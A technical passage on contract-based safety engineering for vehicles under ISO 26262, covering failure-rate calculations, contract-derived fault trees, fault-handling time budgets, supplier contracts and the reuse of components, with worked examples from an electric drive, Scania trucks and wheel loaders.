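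Engineers sometimes confuse the two and treat decomposition as a calculation with failure rates. FS Micro describes a common mistake, which is to square the failure rate of one channel to get the rate for two. The units show that this is wrong: a rate per hour, squared, is a rate per hour *squared*. For two independent channels with small failure rates *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ and a lifetime *T*, the average rate at which both have failed is approximately

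*λ*₁ × *λ*₂ × *T*.

Suppose each channel has a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour and a lifetime of 10,000 hours, and nobody detects or repairs a failed channel. The probability that each channel fails during its lifetime is about 10⁻⁷ × 10,000 = 10⁻³. The probability that both fail is about 10⁻⁶, or an average of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Squaring the hourly rate would give 10⁻¹⁴, which is 10,000 times too low.

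Even the correct formula assumes that the channels fail independently. If 1 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, these failures occur at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. That is ten times the rate at which independent failures disable both channels, so improving the individual channels would help less than removing the common cause.

No comparable calculation exists for the levels themselves. The probability that two programs developed to level B fail together is unknown, and the permitted combinations are rules of the standard rather than results of probability theory. In the extended contract theory, Westman and Nyberg's conclusion that the whole system is reliable enough depends on each part being as reliable as its level specifies. Engineers cannot confirm this for software by measuring a failure rate, because ISO 26262 specifies how to develop the part but does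 not specify such a rate. A low measured error rate, such as that of a trained pedestrian detector on a test set, does not give a component an ASIL either.

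## Adding faults, safety mechanisms and time limits

A correct split shows that a vehicle meets its safety goal as long as every component fulfils its guarantee, but much of safety engineering concerns what happens when one doesn't. Kaiser and colleagues therefore object that contract-based development makes the idealistic assumption that contracts verified during design always hold in operation. Careful processes can prevent many design errors, but hardware parts wear out, and all eventually fail. Once a sensor breaks, a proof that relied on its guarantee is still correct but no longer applies to the vehicle.

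Engineers can use the same contracts for the safety analysis. A guarantee defines correct behaviour precisely, so each way of violating it is a precisely defined failure. Engineers trace the consequences of each failure, add safety mechanisms against the dangerous ones, give these mechanisms their own contracts, and repeat the analysis.

### Broken guarantees as failure modes

A failure mode is one way a component can fail. Kaiser and colleagues derive failure modes from the type of guarantee, as in these examples of a power supply and an airbag controller.

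| Guarantee | What happens instead | Failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| The power supply delivers 10 to 14 volts. | It delivers 9.9 volts. | Too low |
| | It delivers 14.1 volts. | Too high |
| The airbag controller sends the ignition command within 5 ms of a detected crash, and only then. | The command comes after 7 ms. | Too late |
| | The command never comes. | Omission |
| | The command comes without a crash. | Commission |

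A component whose guarantee includes a minimum delay, like the stages in the earlier timing example, can also fail by responding too early. Engineers can add other failure modes to match a guarantee, such as "noisy" for a signal with a noise limit.

Only some of these failures are dangerous. A motor controller may have to keep the speed within 5 per cent of the target for comfort, but within 20 per cent for safety. A 10 per cent error then annoys the driver, but a 25 per cent error can make the vehicle uncontrollable. If the contract includes both limits, engineers can see which violations need a safety mechanism.

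### The electric drive

Kaiser and colleagues tried the method on a small direct-current motor, a simple substitute for an electric car's drive motor. The user sets a target speed with a knob, and a controller adjusts the motor's voltage until the measured speed matches the target. In steady operation without a load, the speed has to stay within 10 revolutions per minute (rpm) of the target, but the safety goals are looser.

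| Safety goal | ASIL | Safe state | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speed does not exceed the target by more than 100 rpm. | C | Motor off | 200 ms |
| No current flows through the motor unless someone has pressed the RUN button. | C | Motor off | 100 ms |

To find the failures that could violate these goals, engineers build a fault tree, which starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. An OR gate in the tree means that any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them have to occur. In a component fault tree, each component has its own section, and the sections connect in the same way as the components' signals. Building one takes three steps:

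1. A tool creates an empty section for each component and proposes failure modes that suit its signals, such as "too high" and "too low" for a voltage.
2. The tool connects the sections along the signal lines.
3. Engineers fill in the logic inside each section, by hand or with simulations in which they inject faults.

The third step requires knowledge of the component, because a failure can change type as it passes through. If the measured motor current is too low, the controller raises the voltage, so "too low" at its input becomes "too high" at its output. Similarly, a speed sensor that reads too low makes the motor run too fast, while one that reads too high only slows it down. The drive's signals also form a control loop, but a fault tree must not contain loops, so someone has to decide where to break the loop.

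In the original design, a single faulty sensor can cause overspeed. Improving the sensor would be expensive, so the designers add a diagnostic function in software. The contract for the current sensor changes as follows:

- Before: the measured current is within 10 per cent of the actual current.
- After: the measured current is within 10 per cent of the actual current, or a signal marks it as invalid within 10 ms. This guarantee has ASIL C.

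The old guarantee was false for any broken sensor, and the controller could not detect this. The new guarantee is weaker, but it lets a failure handler switch off the motor when the handler receives the invalid signal.

For the speed sensor, the design includes an independent estimate. In a motor of this kind,

speed = (voltage − current × resistance) / motor constant.

Suppose the resistance is 1 ohm, the motor constant is 0.01 volts per rpm, and the motor runs at its target of 600 rpm with 7 volts and 1 ampere. The estimate is (7 − 1) / 0.01 = 600 rpm. The sensor then develops a fault and reads 20 per cent too low, so it shows 480 rpm. Without a safety mechanism, the controller would raise the voltage until the sensor showed 600 rpm, when the motor would actually be turning at 750. With the estimate, a comparator finds a difference of 120 rpm at once. If it tolerates at most 80, it triggers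 an emergency shutoff before the motor has sped up. (These figures are invented.)

The engineers then repeat the analysis with the new parts included. Overspeed now requires two failures at the same time: a defective sensor and a diagnostic function that misses the defect. The motor stops whenever the diagnostic function reports a fault, which adds a new failure mode, "unavailable". Stopping violates the requirement for normal operation but not the safety goal. Product management has to judge how often customers will accept it.

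The contract for a diagnostic function also assumes that the function does not fail at the same time as the sensor. Many standards require analysis to support this assumption, so engineers have to examine pairs of failures, and sometimes larger combinations. To test a mechanism, they can feed each failure mode into its inputs and check whether it reacts as its contract requires.

Assumptions about the environment need the same treatment. Kaiser and colleagues give the example of a component assumed to operate below 140 °C. Unless experience justifies this assumption, the design needs a mechanism for the case in which it fails. Implementing a control function in software adds new assumptions, such as regular processor time, which can also fail.

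*Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of design patterns for safe systems, found that many lack a contract from which an engineer could work out how the pattern reduces a hazard. In *Contract-based Safety*, Oertel, Mahdi and colleagues (2014) had already offered wording for such contracts, covering safety mechanisms, safe states and operation at reduced performance, with instructions for engineers without a background in formal methods. Kaiser and colleagues tested most of their approach on a 1:8 scale model car and found it easy to learn, but a test on a motor with a handful of signals is little guide to the effort needed for a whole vehicle.

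### Fault trees from contracts alone

Filling in the logic by hand takes time and invites mistakes. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Formal Safety Assessment via Contract-Based Design*, generate the whole tree automatically from a correct split. They add two yes-or-no variables to each component: *f*ᴼ is true if the component fails to keep its guarantee, and *f*ᴵ is true if its environment fails to meet the assumptions. The contract (*A*, *G*) then becomes

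(¬*f*ᴵ → *A*, ¬*f*ᴼ → *G*).

The assumptions hold unless the environment has failed, and the guarantee holds unless the component has failed. For each component made up of smaller ones, the tool searches for the smallest combinations of failures in the component's parts and environment that allow a violation of its guarantee. These combinations, called minimal cut sets, become the gates of the tree, and the tool repeats the search one level down.

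The main example is an aircraft's wheel brakes. The contract for the whole brake system assumes that two pedal sensors send matching signals, and that two hydraulic supplies ("green" and "blue") and electrical power are available. The brake system contains three subsystems that can each stop the wheels.

| Brake system | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Matching pedal signals, green supply, electrical power | It brakes when the pilot presses the pedals. |
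| Alternate | Blue supply | It brakes if the normal system does not. |
| Emergency | Nothing | It brakes if neither of the others does. |

Let *N*, *L* and *E* stand for failures of the normal, alternate and emergency systems, and *S* for a failure of the assumptions about the pedal signals and supplies. The tool finds that the aircraft can lose its brakes if

(*N* ∧ *L* ∧ *E*) ∨ (*S* ∧ *E*).

Either all three systems fail, or the emergency system fails when the others lack what they need. The full tree matches almost one to one the tree that specialists drew by hand for an aviation guideline.

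Bozzano and colleagues prove that the tree covers every combination of basic failures that can violate the top guarantee, given the contracts. However, the tree can also include combinations that are harmless in reality. In the brake example, if only the green supply fails, the alternate system still works on the blue one, and the aircraft can brake without the emergency system. But the variable *S* does not distinguish the loss of one supply from the loss of all of them, so the tree includes any such loss together with *E* as a possible cause.

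The tree also depends on how engineers write the contracts. In an earlier specification of the brakes, two redundant control units each had a single guarantee that the unit either commands braking or marks itself as invalid. The tool reported each unit as a single point of failure, because a unit that violates this guarantee can mark itself as valid without ever commanding braking, and the other unit then never takes over. Bozzano and colleagues split the guarantee into one for braking and one for the validity signal, and the single points of failure disappeared. The safety contract for Kaiser and colleagues' current sensor has the same "either correct or invalid" form. An engineer who gave it to this tool as one guarantee would probably get a similar result, because violating it means that both the sensor and its diagnostic function have failed.

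Working level by level makes the method fast. With 29 possible faults, it took 1.8 seconds, compared with 582 seconds for a method that analyses the whole system at once and has to list 3,316 minimal cut sets. But the method treats each component as either faulty or not for the whole history of the system, so the tree cannot show that a fault is harmless if the system reacts quickly enough. The tree also contains no probabilities, and the method does not handle circular dependencies between failures.

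### Trees for a fuel gauge and a truck's steering

A variable that records only whether a guarantee fails cannot distinguish a float that is too high from one that is too low. Both faults violate the same requirement on the truck's fuel tank, but only the first is dangerous. Andersson therefore had to add failure modes to Scania's contract structure. Each requirement has a logical formula that specifies how the failure modes of its assumptions affect it.

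The resulting tree for the gauge has 16 possible causes, including the fuel tank, the driver and individual programs, and any one of them is enough to leave the truck without fuel. This is too pessimistic, because the tree leaves out error handling. The voltage check that turns a short circuit into an error value appears only in the text of a requirement, and Andersson's program does not interpret that text.

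Scania's dual-circuit steering has a backup, but a fault in the mechanical steering alone can still cause the loss of steering. Otherwise, losing steering takes a fault in the primary hydraulic circuit together with one of nine other faults. These include faults in the secondary circuit, a flow sensor and the instrument cluster, which has to display a warning. They again include the driver, because the backup's requirement covers only the first minute after a red warning, and the driver has to stop within that time.

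The generated trees were identical to those Andersson drew by hand from the same requirements, so the program works as intended. It is harder to judge whether the requirements contain enough information, because Scania did not normally use fault trees and neither system had complete data on how failures spread. For the fuel gauge, a tree drawn with a Scania engineer differed from the generated one mainly in which parts it broke down further. The method leaves out dependent failures and failures where the order of events matters, such as a sensor fault that goes unnoticed only if the diagnostic function has failed first. Engineers can add common causes to the finished tree by hand, but event order would need a different kind of gate.

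Contracts can also help find the cause of a failure after it occurs. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) starts from a system-level failure and uses the composition of the contracts to identify the component contract that failed.

### How long a fault can last

A safety mechanism must act correctly and in time. ISO 26262 defines the fault tolerant time interval as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The time for handling the fault must be shorter than this interval. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that the handling time consists of the time to detect the fault and the time to reach a safe state.

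In the electric drive, the current sensor's diagnostic function needs up to 10 ms to report a fault. The STOP button may take 100 ms to bring the motor current down to almost zero. If the emergency shutoff were equally slow, handling a fault could take 110 ms. That is fast enough for the overspeed goal, which allows 200 ms, but too slow for the other goal, which allows 100 ms. The emergency shutoff therefore has to be faster than the STOP button's shutoff.

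Fault handling takes longer if a function is spread over many control units, because each adds a delay. Moving the function to one central computer saves time but creates a single point of failure.

Engineers can usually record exactly when a fault occurs, but they must judge when the hazardous event begins. In *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024) propose a more objective method. They rate the danger of a collision from 0 to 100, using factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. They then measure the time from an injected fault until the rating passes a threshold, which someone still has to choose. The shortest time measured for each hazard is its fault tolerant time interval.

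*A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 calls for dividing the interval appropriately among the components but gives very little guidance on how to do so.

### A car with lidar and camera

*Providing Evidence for Correct and Timely Functioning of Software Safety Mechanisms*, by Becker, Koopmann and colleagues (2023) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), works through such a division for an automated car. The car follows a route and avoids obstacles, which it detects with a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The hazard is that the car does not brake when it needs to and hits something. In the example, either one sensor fails permanently, or one or both fail briefly.

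The system comes from the PANORAMA Research Project's *The MobSTr dataset*. The dataset builds on a challenge that researchers from Bosch and the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia set for designers of timing analysis tools. Its contributors do not claim that its contents are complete or correct. Becker and colleagues call their time constants a rough guess.

| Constant | Value |
|---|---|
| Time available for reacting to an obstacle | 2.57 s |
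| Braking time | 2.0 s |
| Sensor processing | 50 ms |
| Actuators | 100 ms |

From first detecting the obstacle to stopping in front of it, the car has 2.57 + 2.0 = 4.57 seconds, which is an upper limit for the fault tolerant time interval. The system has much less time to handle the fault. It has to begin braking within the first 2.57 seconds, the fault becomes visible only at the sensor's output, and the actuators need time to respond:

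2.57 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 2.42 seconds.

The paper assigns the safety goal a time limit of 2.43 seconds. The 10 ms difference is small, since a car at 50 km/h travels 14 centimetres in that time.

The car keeps its current driving plan while the data are faulty, because it cannot reach a safe state by switching off as the electric drive can. It updates the plan once valid data arrive.

| Requirement | Limit |
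|---|---|
| Prevent the omission of a necessary braking manoeuvre | 2.43 s |
| Detect objects, even if the lidar or camera fails | 1006 ms |
| Of which: identify the sensor failure | 66 ms |
| Of which: compensate for the failure | 940 ms |

About 1.4 seconds remain for planning the manoeuvre and controlling the car.

### Contracts for normal and recovery modes

Each of the two sensors has a program called a grabber, which checks the sensor's data and passes on valid data. A localisation program then works out where the objects are, and a fusion program combines the results from both sensors into one list of objects. Both grabbers assume that new data arrive every 66 ms. The other contracts below also have assumptions about the signals between the programs, but the paper omits these assumptions for brevity.

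| Component | Guarantee | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar grabber | After valid data, it enters normal mode and passes them on. | 5–60 ms |
| | After faulty data, it enters recovery mode. | 5–60 ms |
| Camera grabber | The same for the camera | 7–60 ms |
| Localisation by lidar | It outputs object positions. | 120–795 ms |
| Localisation by camera | It outputs the objects' outlines in the image. | 20–55 ms |
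| Fusion | It outputs the combined list. | 5–25 ms |

The fusion program can manage with one sensor. Object detection as a whole is therefore in recovery mode only if both grabbers are. Its own contract has three guarantees:

- In normal mode, an object list follows valid data after 100 to 1006 ms.
- In normal mode, a switch to recovery mode follows faulty data after 5 to 66 ms.
- In recovery mode, an object list follows valid data after 100 to 940 ms.

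The slowest route through the programs is the one for the lidar:

60 + 795 + 25 = 880 ms.

This leaves 60 ms to spare in recovery mode and 126 ms in normal mode. Lidar localisation takes 90 per cent of the total, so a delay there is most likely to push the total over the limit. The camera route takes at most 60 + 55 + 25 = 140 ms and has 800 ms to spare in recovery mode.

Suppose both sensors deliver faulty data at 0 ms. Both grabbers are in recovery mode by 60 ms. Valid data arrive at 66 ms, and the list that includes the lidar's objects follows by 66 + 880 = 946 ms, within the limit of 1006 ms.

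If the next data are also faulty, valid data do not arrive until 132 ms, and the list may not follow until 1012 ms. That is 6 ms too late, but no component has violated its contract, because the 940 ms limit starts with the valid data. The contracts therefore need an additional assumption about how long both sensors can fail at once, or the designers have to use some of the 1.4 seconds they reserved for planning and control.

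The paper's figures and formulas are not entirely consistent. One of its constants is a response time of less than 800 ms for the whole control unit, although the lidar route may take 880 ms before planning begins. The calculation of the 2.43 seconds does not use this constant. In the printed contract for the camera grabber, the output has the name of the lidar signal, so no contract guarantees the camera image that the localisation program needs. This looks like a copying error that a check of the variable names would find.

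Modes also have to be consistent across components. Kröger, Koopmann and colleagues (2023), in *Contract-Based Specification of Mode-Dependent Timing Behavior*, describe this kind of contract in more detail. Kröger and Fränzle (2024), in *Mode Management in Contract-Based Design*, propose a way to coordinate mode changes.

### What the model checking established

Adding up the limits shows that the contracts fit together. Whether the software meets them is a separate question, because several programs share a processor and can interrupt one another. Becker and colleagues examined this with a model checker, a program that explores all the states a model can reach. The model includes the execution time of each program and the rules by which the processor switches between them. Three kinds of parts work together:

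- Event generators produce sensor data at the times that the assumptions allow, and mark some of the data as faulty.
- Models of the programs process the data, with separate branches for valid and faulty data.
- Observers watch the outputs, and each one enters a "bad" state if the system violates its guarantee.

The model checker found that the system cannot reach any bad state, so the modelled software satisfies all the contracts. It also found errors in an earlier version of the example and confirmed that the original version of the challenge could not meet its timing requirements. The model advances in fixed time steps because, for most models with continuous time and programs that interrupt one another, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a bad state is reachable.

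The result depends on the execution times in the model and on the assumption that the grabbers can recognise faulty data. In the model, each fault comes with a marker that the grabber reads. A real lidar with a dirty lens may deliver plausible data that omits half of the objects, and the grabber would then stay in normal mode.

The contracts limit when an object list arrives, but they do not require it to be correct or to come from the data that started the timing. With only the camera working, a list can arrive after 7 + 20 + 5 = 32 ms, earlier than the 100 ms minimum. This does not violate the guarantee as the paper words it, because the guarantee only requires some list to arrive between 100 and 1006 ms, and a list from later camera data is enough.

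The model checker also does not test the constants behind the limits. If the car had only 1 second to react to an obstacle instead of 2.57, it would have 850 ms to handle a fault, and the lidar route, at 880 ms, would already be too slow. The model checker would still report that the software satisfies its contracts, because it takes the limits of 1006 and 940 ms as given.

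## Passing contracts to suppliers and reusing components

A single team wrote the automated car's time limits and checked the programs against them, but in most vehicle projects one company sets a limit and another has to meet it. ISO 26262 covers two ways for a supplier to develop a component. A manufacturer can order the component for a particular vehicle, and the two companies then agree on who does which safety work. Or the supplier can assume the requirements and develop the component before anyone knows which vehicle will use it.

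### The agreement between manufacturer and supplier

For a component built to order, the customer and the supplier write a development interface agreement. According to Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, each side names a safety manager in the agreement, and they agree who carries out which activities, which documents they exchange and which safety targets apply. *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management* (Frese, Hatebur and colleagues, 2018) describes the practice at Ford. It adds that the companies set a date and a depth of review for each document, and decide whether the supplier hands it over or only shows it on site. ISO applies the same rules between a supplier and its own subcontractors.

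Such an agreement divides the work but does not describe what the component has to do. *A structured and systematic model-based development method for automotive systems* (Beckers, Côté and colleagues, 2016) proposes a procedure for describing this, based on Ford's process. Its example is a fictitious three-wheeler that leans into bends, depending on its speed and steering angle. Leaning unintentionally at high speed could cause an accident, so the supplier of the speed sensor receives a requirement with ASIL C.

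| Field | What the supplier receives |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Provide the correct vehicle speed within a given tolerance, or mark it as invalid. |
| Purpose | The vehicle uses the speed to calculate the correct tilting angle. |
| Safe state | The sensor marks the speed as invalid or sends no speed. |
| Verification | Review the design, test the vehicle at all speeds, and insert faults in the sensor. |
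| Acceptance | The speed is correct, and faults lead to the "invalid" mark. |

The supplier returns a description of the sensor's architecture. In it, the supplier has to explain any redundancy, including whether the redundant parts are identical and how the design handles dependent failures, as well as how the sensor detects hidden faults, how long this takes and what happens next. The manufacturer then analyses the safety of the whole system, because only the manufacturer knows all of it. To check the supplier's work, Frese and colleagues recommend comparing every technical safety requirement with the supplier's version and spot-checking the more detailed, lower-level requirements.

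The table has no field for assumptions. Suppose the sensor counts wheel turns and the supplier assumes a tyre circumference of 2.0 metres. If the manufacturer fits tyres with a circumference of 2.2 metres, the sensor reports 100 km/h when the vehicle is travelling at 110 km/h. Both companies could fill in every field without noticing the mismatch. A contract would list the circumference as an assumption and make the manufacturer responsible for meeting it. The supplier can then check the component, and the manufacturer can check its environment. The supplier can also offer a contract that refines the manufacturer's, for example one that guarantees a smaller error and allows a wider range of tyres.

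### Components developed before their vehicle

A safety element out of context is a component that a supplier develops under ISO 26262 as usual, but based on assumed safety requirements and an assumed surrounding design. It cannot be a complete item, because an item provides a function of a particular vehicle. Typical candidates are operating systems, software libraries and microcontrollers. The component comes with a safety manual. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, defines this manual as a description of the constraints and the activities required for integration. In the example of the chip whose manual assumed an external watchdog, the project ignored one of these constraints.

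An off-the-shelf component of this kind does not need a development interface agreement, but the integrator has to validate the supplier's assumptions in the actual vehicle. Part 10 of the standard, which contains only guidance, gives examples for systems, hardware and software (ISO, 2018). In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues object that the standard tells engineers to make and validate assumptions without explaining how to do so systematically, and they propose using contracts for this.

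### Strong and weak contracts

A reusable component can behave differently in different vehicles. If its contract assumes everything that any of its guarantees might need, few vehicles will meet the assumptions. If it assumes very little, it can guarantee very little. Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues address this in *Strong and Weak Contract Formalism for Third-Party Component Reuse* by giving each component two kinds of contract:

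- A strong contract (*A*, *G*) applies wherever anyone uses the component. If a vehicle does not meet *A*, the integrator must not use the component there.
- A weak contract (*B*, *H*) applies only in some vehicles. If a vehicle does not meet *B*, the integrator can still use the component but cannot rely on *H*.

A component *M* satisfies its contracts if

*A* ∩ *M* ⊆ *G*, and *A* ∩ *B* ∩ *M* ⊆ *H* for every weak contract (*B*, *H*).

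*G* still holds when *B* fails, unlike in Damm and colleagues' scheme, where one guarantee depends on both kinds of assumption. Response times are a typical subject for weak contracts because they depend on the processor and the compiler.

### One component in two wheel loaders

Šljivo and colleagues tried the method on software for wheel loaders, construction machines that lift and carry material with a hydraulic arm. When the operator presses a button, the software moves the arm to a stored position, and moving the control lever stops it. The hazards include unintended arm movement and hydraulic leaks, which can spray a mist of oil that ignites on a hot surface. With a leak, the arm rises slowly or never reaches the stored position, so the software includes a timer to detect this.

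The developers wrote six contracts without a particular machine in mind, then used the component in two loaders. The large loader works on closed construction sites, and its arm takes about 10 seconds to rise under full load. The small loader also works in public places, and its arm is twice as fast.

| Contract | Assumption | Guarantee | Met in large loader | Met in small loader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
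| Speed (strong) | The speed limit setting is 0 to 20 km/h. | The function is off when the speed signal exceeds the limit. | yes | yes |
| Inputs (strong) | The lever signal is within ±1 radian. | The function is off when the lever is not at zero or another input is out of range. | yes | yes |
| Timer (strong) | The timer setting is 1 to 1.2 times the arm's raising time. | The function switches off when a movement exceeds the timer setting. | yes | yes |
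| Values (weak) | The arm angle and the stored position have no wrong values. | The command to the hydraulics has no wrong values. | no | no |
| Commands (weak) | There is no false button signal and no missing lever signal. | The function does not start by itself. | yes | yes |
| Accuracy (weak) | The arm angle is accurate to 0.02 radians and the hydraulics to 0.01, and the stored position is exact. | The arm stops within 0.04 radians of the stored position. | no | yes |

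The accuracy guarantee allows a total error of 0.04 radians, which is the sum of the two assumed errors and 0.01 radians for the software's own command. At the end of a 3-metre arm, that is 12 centimetres. The large loader does not need this precision, so its engineers class the requirement as QM and accept that the contract does not apply. On the small loader the requirement has ASIL B, so its engineers chose a better angle sensor and added a code that detects accidental changes to the stored position. Meeting the assumption of the "values" contract would have been too expensive.

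The strong contracts guard against wrong settings. The timer must be set between 10 and 12 seconds on the large loader and between 5 and 6 seconds on the small one. An engineer who copied a setting of 10 seconds to the small loader would violate a strong assumption, and a leak could go unnoticed for about twice as long as intended.

### From contracts to a safety argument

The developers attach evidence to each contract, such as test results, along with the ASIL for which that evidence is rigorous enough. Once the integrator knows which contracts apply, a tool can select their evidence and generate part of the safety argument. The main claim is that the component meets its safety requirements. Below it, the argument has to show that the strong contracts hold, that the contracts do not contradict one another, and that they cover each requirement. Every contract then leads to two further claims:

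- Other components' contracts guarantee its assumptions.
- The contract is sufficiently complete, as the attached evidence shows.

The small loader's argument includes the "accuracy" contract with its failure analysis and unit tests, but the large loader's argument leaves them out. It also omits the requirement to stop a movement that takes too long, though it still includes the "timer" contract. Šljivo and colleagues give no specific reason for omitting the requirement, and an oil fire would endanger the driver of either machine.

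Generating the argument is only partly automatic. Engineers have to match the assumed requirements with the real ones and judge whether the contracts are enough to meet them. Sljivo (2018) automates more of the assembly in *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems*, but stresses that comparing contracts does not show that the system behaves as they specify, which requires additional evidence. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) likewise uses the assumptions as an argument's premises and the guarantee as its conclusion, and leaves the steps between them to specialists.

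### Checks on delivery and after a change

The integrator has four things to do when a reusable component arrives:

1. Compare the safety requirements that the supplier assumed with those of the actual vehicle.
2. Check that the vehicle meets every strong assumption, and the weak assumptions behind every guarantee that it needs.
3. Repeat any test whose result depends on the vehicle's processor, compiler or settings.
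4. Analyse the complete system for hazards and for conditions that no contract mentions.

The third and fourth come from Graydon and Bate's *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, the most detailed critique of the approach.

In the longer report on the loaders, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues distinguish three reasons a comparison of contracts can fail: contradictory contracts, unmet assumptions and missing assumptions. An assumption is missing, for example, when one component's timing contract specifies the compiler settings but a related contract does not mention them. If an assumption is unmet, the integrator can replace the component, modify it or add a small program that converts its signals.

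Engineers have to reassess all of a component's contracts after a change to the component, the system design or an existing contract. Updating a trained model would count as such a change. If the engineers only add an assumption, they need to reassess just the contracts about the same kind of behaviour, such as timing.

### Graydon and Bate's objections

Graydon and Bate argue that both safety and the evidence for it depend on the system. A program that estimates the fuel level has neither mass nor energy, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself. It affects safety only in a vehicle that is hard to control when the engine stops. A supplier who writes safety contracts for such a program therefore has to guess what future vehicles will require.

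Evidence is also hard to transfer. If an integrator compiles the same source code for a different processor, the earlier tests no longer show that the resulting program works. In one example, a contract guarantees that a program for reading a fuel sensor takes at most 1 millisecond. The guarantee assumes a particular processor at about 200 megahertz, a particular compiler without optimisation, no use of cache memory and no interruptions. Few other vehicles will meet all these assumptions, and the list may still be incomplete.

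Another objection is that one contract has to serve several purposes. Suppose it states that a program needs at most 4 kibibytes of memory. An engineer choosing components treats this as a rough indication from an earlier product, while the system designer treats it as a budget that may change. In a safety case, it is a claim that needs evidence. Someone who mistakes the rough indication for a proven limit could approve an unsafe system.

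The most fundamental objection is that nobody can list every assumption. A formal model may oversimplify the world, and developers do not notice everything their software relies on. For instance, a component may briefly suspend interrupts, the signals that make a processor handle urgent events. Its developers may not think this worth mentioning, but another program on the same processor could then respond too late. Graydon and Bate conclude that engineers must not treat a component as safe just because the vehicle meets all the component's stated assumptions.

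### An integration that passes every check

The loader contracts can illustrate this last objection. Suppose a third loader, which also drives on public roads, reuses the component with a speed limit setting of 10 km/h. On the small loader, a failed speed sensor sends the value 255. On the third loader, the control unit replaces a missing speed with 0. (These details are invented, but the contracts are the published ones.)

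| After the speed sensor fails | Small loader | Third loader |
|---|---|---|
| Speed signal | 255 km/h | 0 km/h |
| Within the valid range of 0 to 200 km/h | no | yes |
| Above the limit of 10 km/h | yes | no |
| Automatic positioning | off | available |

The third loader meets all the strong assumptions and the weak ones that the small loader meets. The component also passes its tests. The sensor then fails while the loader is travelling at 30 km/h, the driver touches the button by accident, and the arm rises in traffic.

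No component has violated its contract. The safety requirement is that the function is off at high speed, but the "speed" contract covers only the speed *signal*, and none of the six contracts assumes that this signal is correct. The published safety argument adds an assumption, missing from the contract itself, that the speed is between 0 and 200 km/h, but a false value of 0 satisfies it. An engineer could find the gap when judging, by inspection, whether the "speed" contract is enough to meet the requirement.

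### How far the replies go

Graydon and Bate suggest remedies for some of their objections. Each contract could have a field for its status, such as "design target" or "confirmed", and another for how much confidence it deserves. The memory figure would then be labelled "informative only" until someone had evidence for it. This largely resolves the confusion of roles, if engineers keep the labels up to date.

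Another proposal is to divide a component's safety argument into two parts. One part contains evidence that does not depend on the vehicle, such as a review showing that the test plan covers the requirements. The other has marked gaps for test results that the integrator must supply. This shows which evidence can be reused, but the integrator still has to repeat the tests, so reuse saves less work than one might expect from the contracts alone.

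Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues partly solve the problem of missing assumptions in *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems* by deriving contracts from a fault tree. For each failure of the component, the contract guarantees that the failure does not occur and assumes that the causes below it in the tree are absent. AND gates become "or" in the assumptions. For example, if braking is late only when two systems are both late, the contract needs to assume only that at least one of them is on time. Engineers can then compare the contract with the tree and look for causes that no assumption covers. For the third loader, a tree for "arm moves at high speed" should include a speed signal that is too low as a cause, which would reveal the missing assumption.

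The method cannot find causes that are missing from the tree. In an aircraft braking example where the brakes must respond within 10 milliseconds, Sljivo and colleagues had to add the processor and compiler to the assumptions themselves. They also reduce the number of assumptions by using a simple, independent safety mechanism. If no braking command arrives within 9 milliseconds, the mechanism activates the emergency brake within 1 more millisecond. Its contract lists no assumptions, although a timer needs power and a working clock to measure 9 milliseconds.

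*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends a written argument that the list of assumptions is complete. A reviewer can then check whether the manufacturer has considered how people will use the vehicle, and whether the supplier has considered how the component fits into it. This makes omissions easier to find but cannot prove that there are none. The objection about unstated assumptions therefore still applies, and contracts cannot replace a safety analysis of the complete vehicle.

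The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows the harm such an omission can do. Its navigation software, reused from Ariane 4, included a calculation needed only before lift-off. The engineers let the calculation continue during the flight, where it caused an arithmetic error. According to ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of inquiry board report* (1996), the rocket lost all guidance and attitude information 37 seconds after the main engine started. Sljivo and colleagues cite the accident as an example of how an analysis of causes can miss an important assumption. In ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, the board called for tests of the complete system with realistic data, and for the company responsible for the whole rocket to help review the software of each piece of equipment.

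## What tools can check and how far industry uses contracts

A vehicle project has too many contracts for engineers to compare them all by hand. Software tools can do part of the checking at three depths. Deeper checks catch more errors but require engineers to formalise more.

| Check | What engineers must formalise | Errors it can find | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links and variable names | Components, port variables and the links between requirements | A requirement on the wrong component, a forbidden link, an integrity level that is too low | Wrong content, such as a reversed inequality sign |
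| Refinement | Also the assumptions and guarantees, as logical formulas | Component contracts that are not sufficient for the contract of the whole | Formulas that do not express what the engineers meant, and components that violate their contracts |
| Code | Also contracts for the functions in a program | Code that violates its contract | False assumptions about hardware and timing, and side effects that no contract mentions |

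For example, a check of names misses the reversed inequality sign in the printed requirements for Scania's fuel gauge, but a refinement check would find it. If a programmer reversed the sign in the code instead, only a check of the code would find the mistake.

### Links and variable names at Scania

Scania tried out the first kind of check in a specification tool that looks like an ordinary text editor. Engineers write requirements in free text but insert each port variable as a link to the company's architecture data. If someone renames a variable, the new name appears in every requirement that mentions it.

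The tool compares each specification with the architecture. In the fuel display system, it warns an engineer who does any of the following:

- lists the fuel rate as a port variable of the whole system, although that signal only passes between control units inside it
- assigns a requirement to a component whose position in the architecture does not fit the requirement's links
- uses a requirement on the coordinator's own hardware as an assumption of the coordinator, although assumptions must concern something outside the component
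- gives a requirement too low an integrity level

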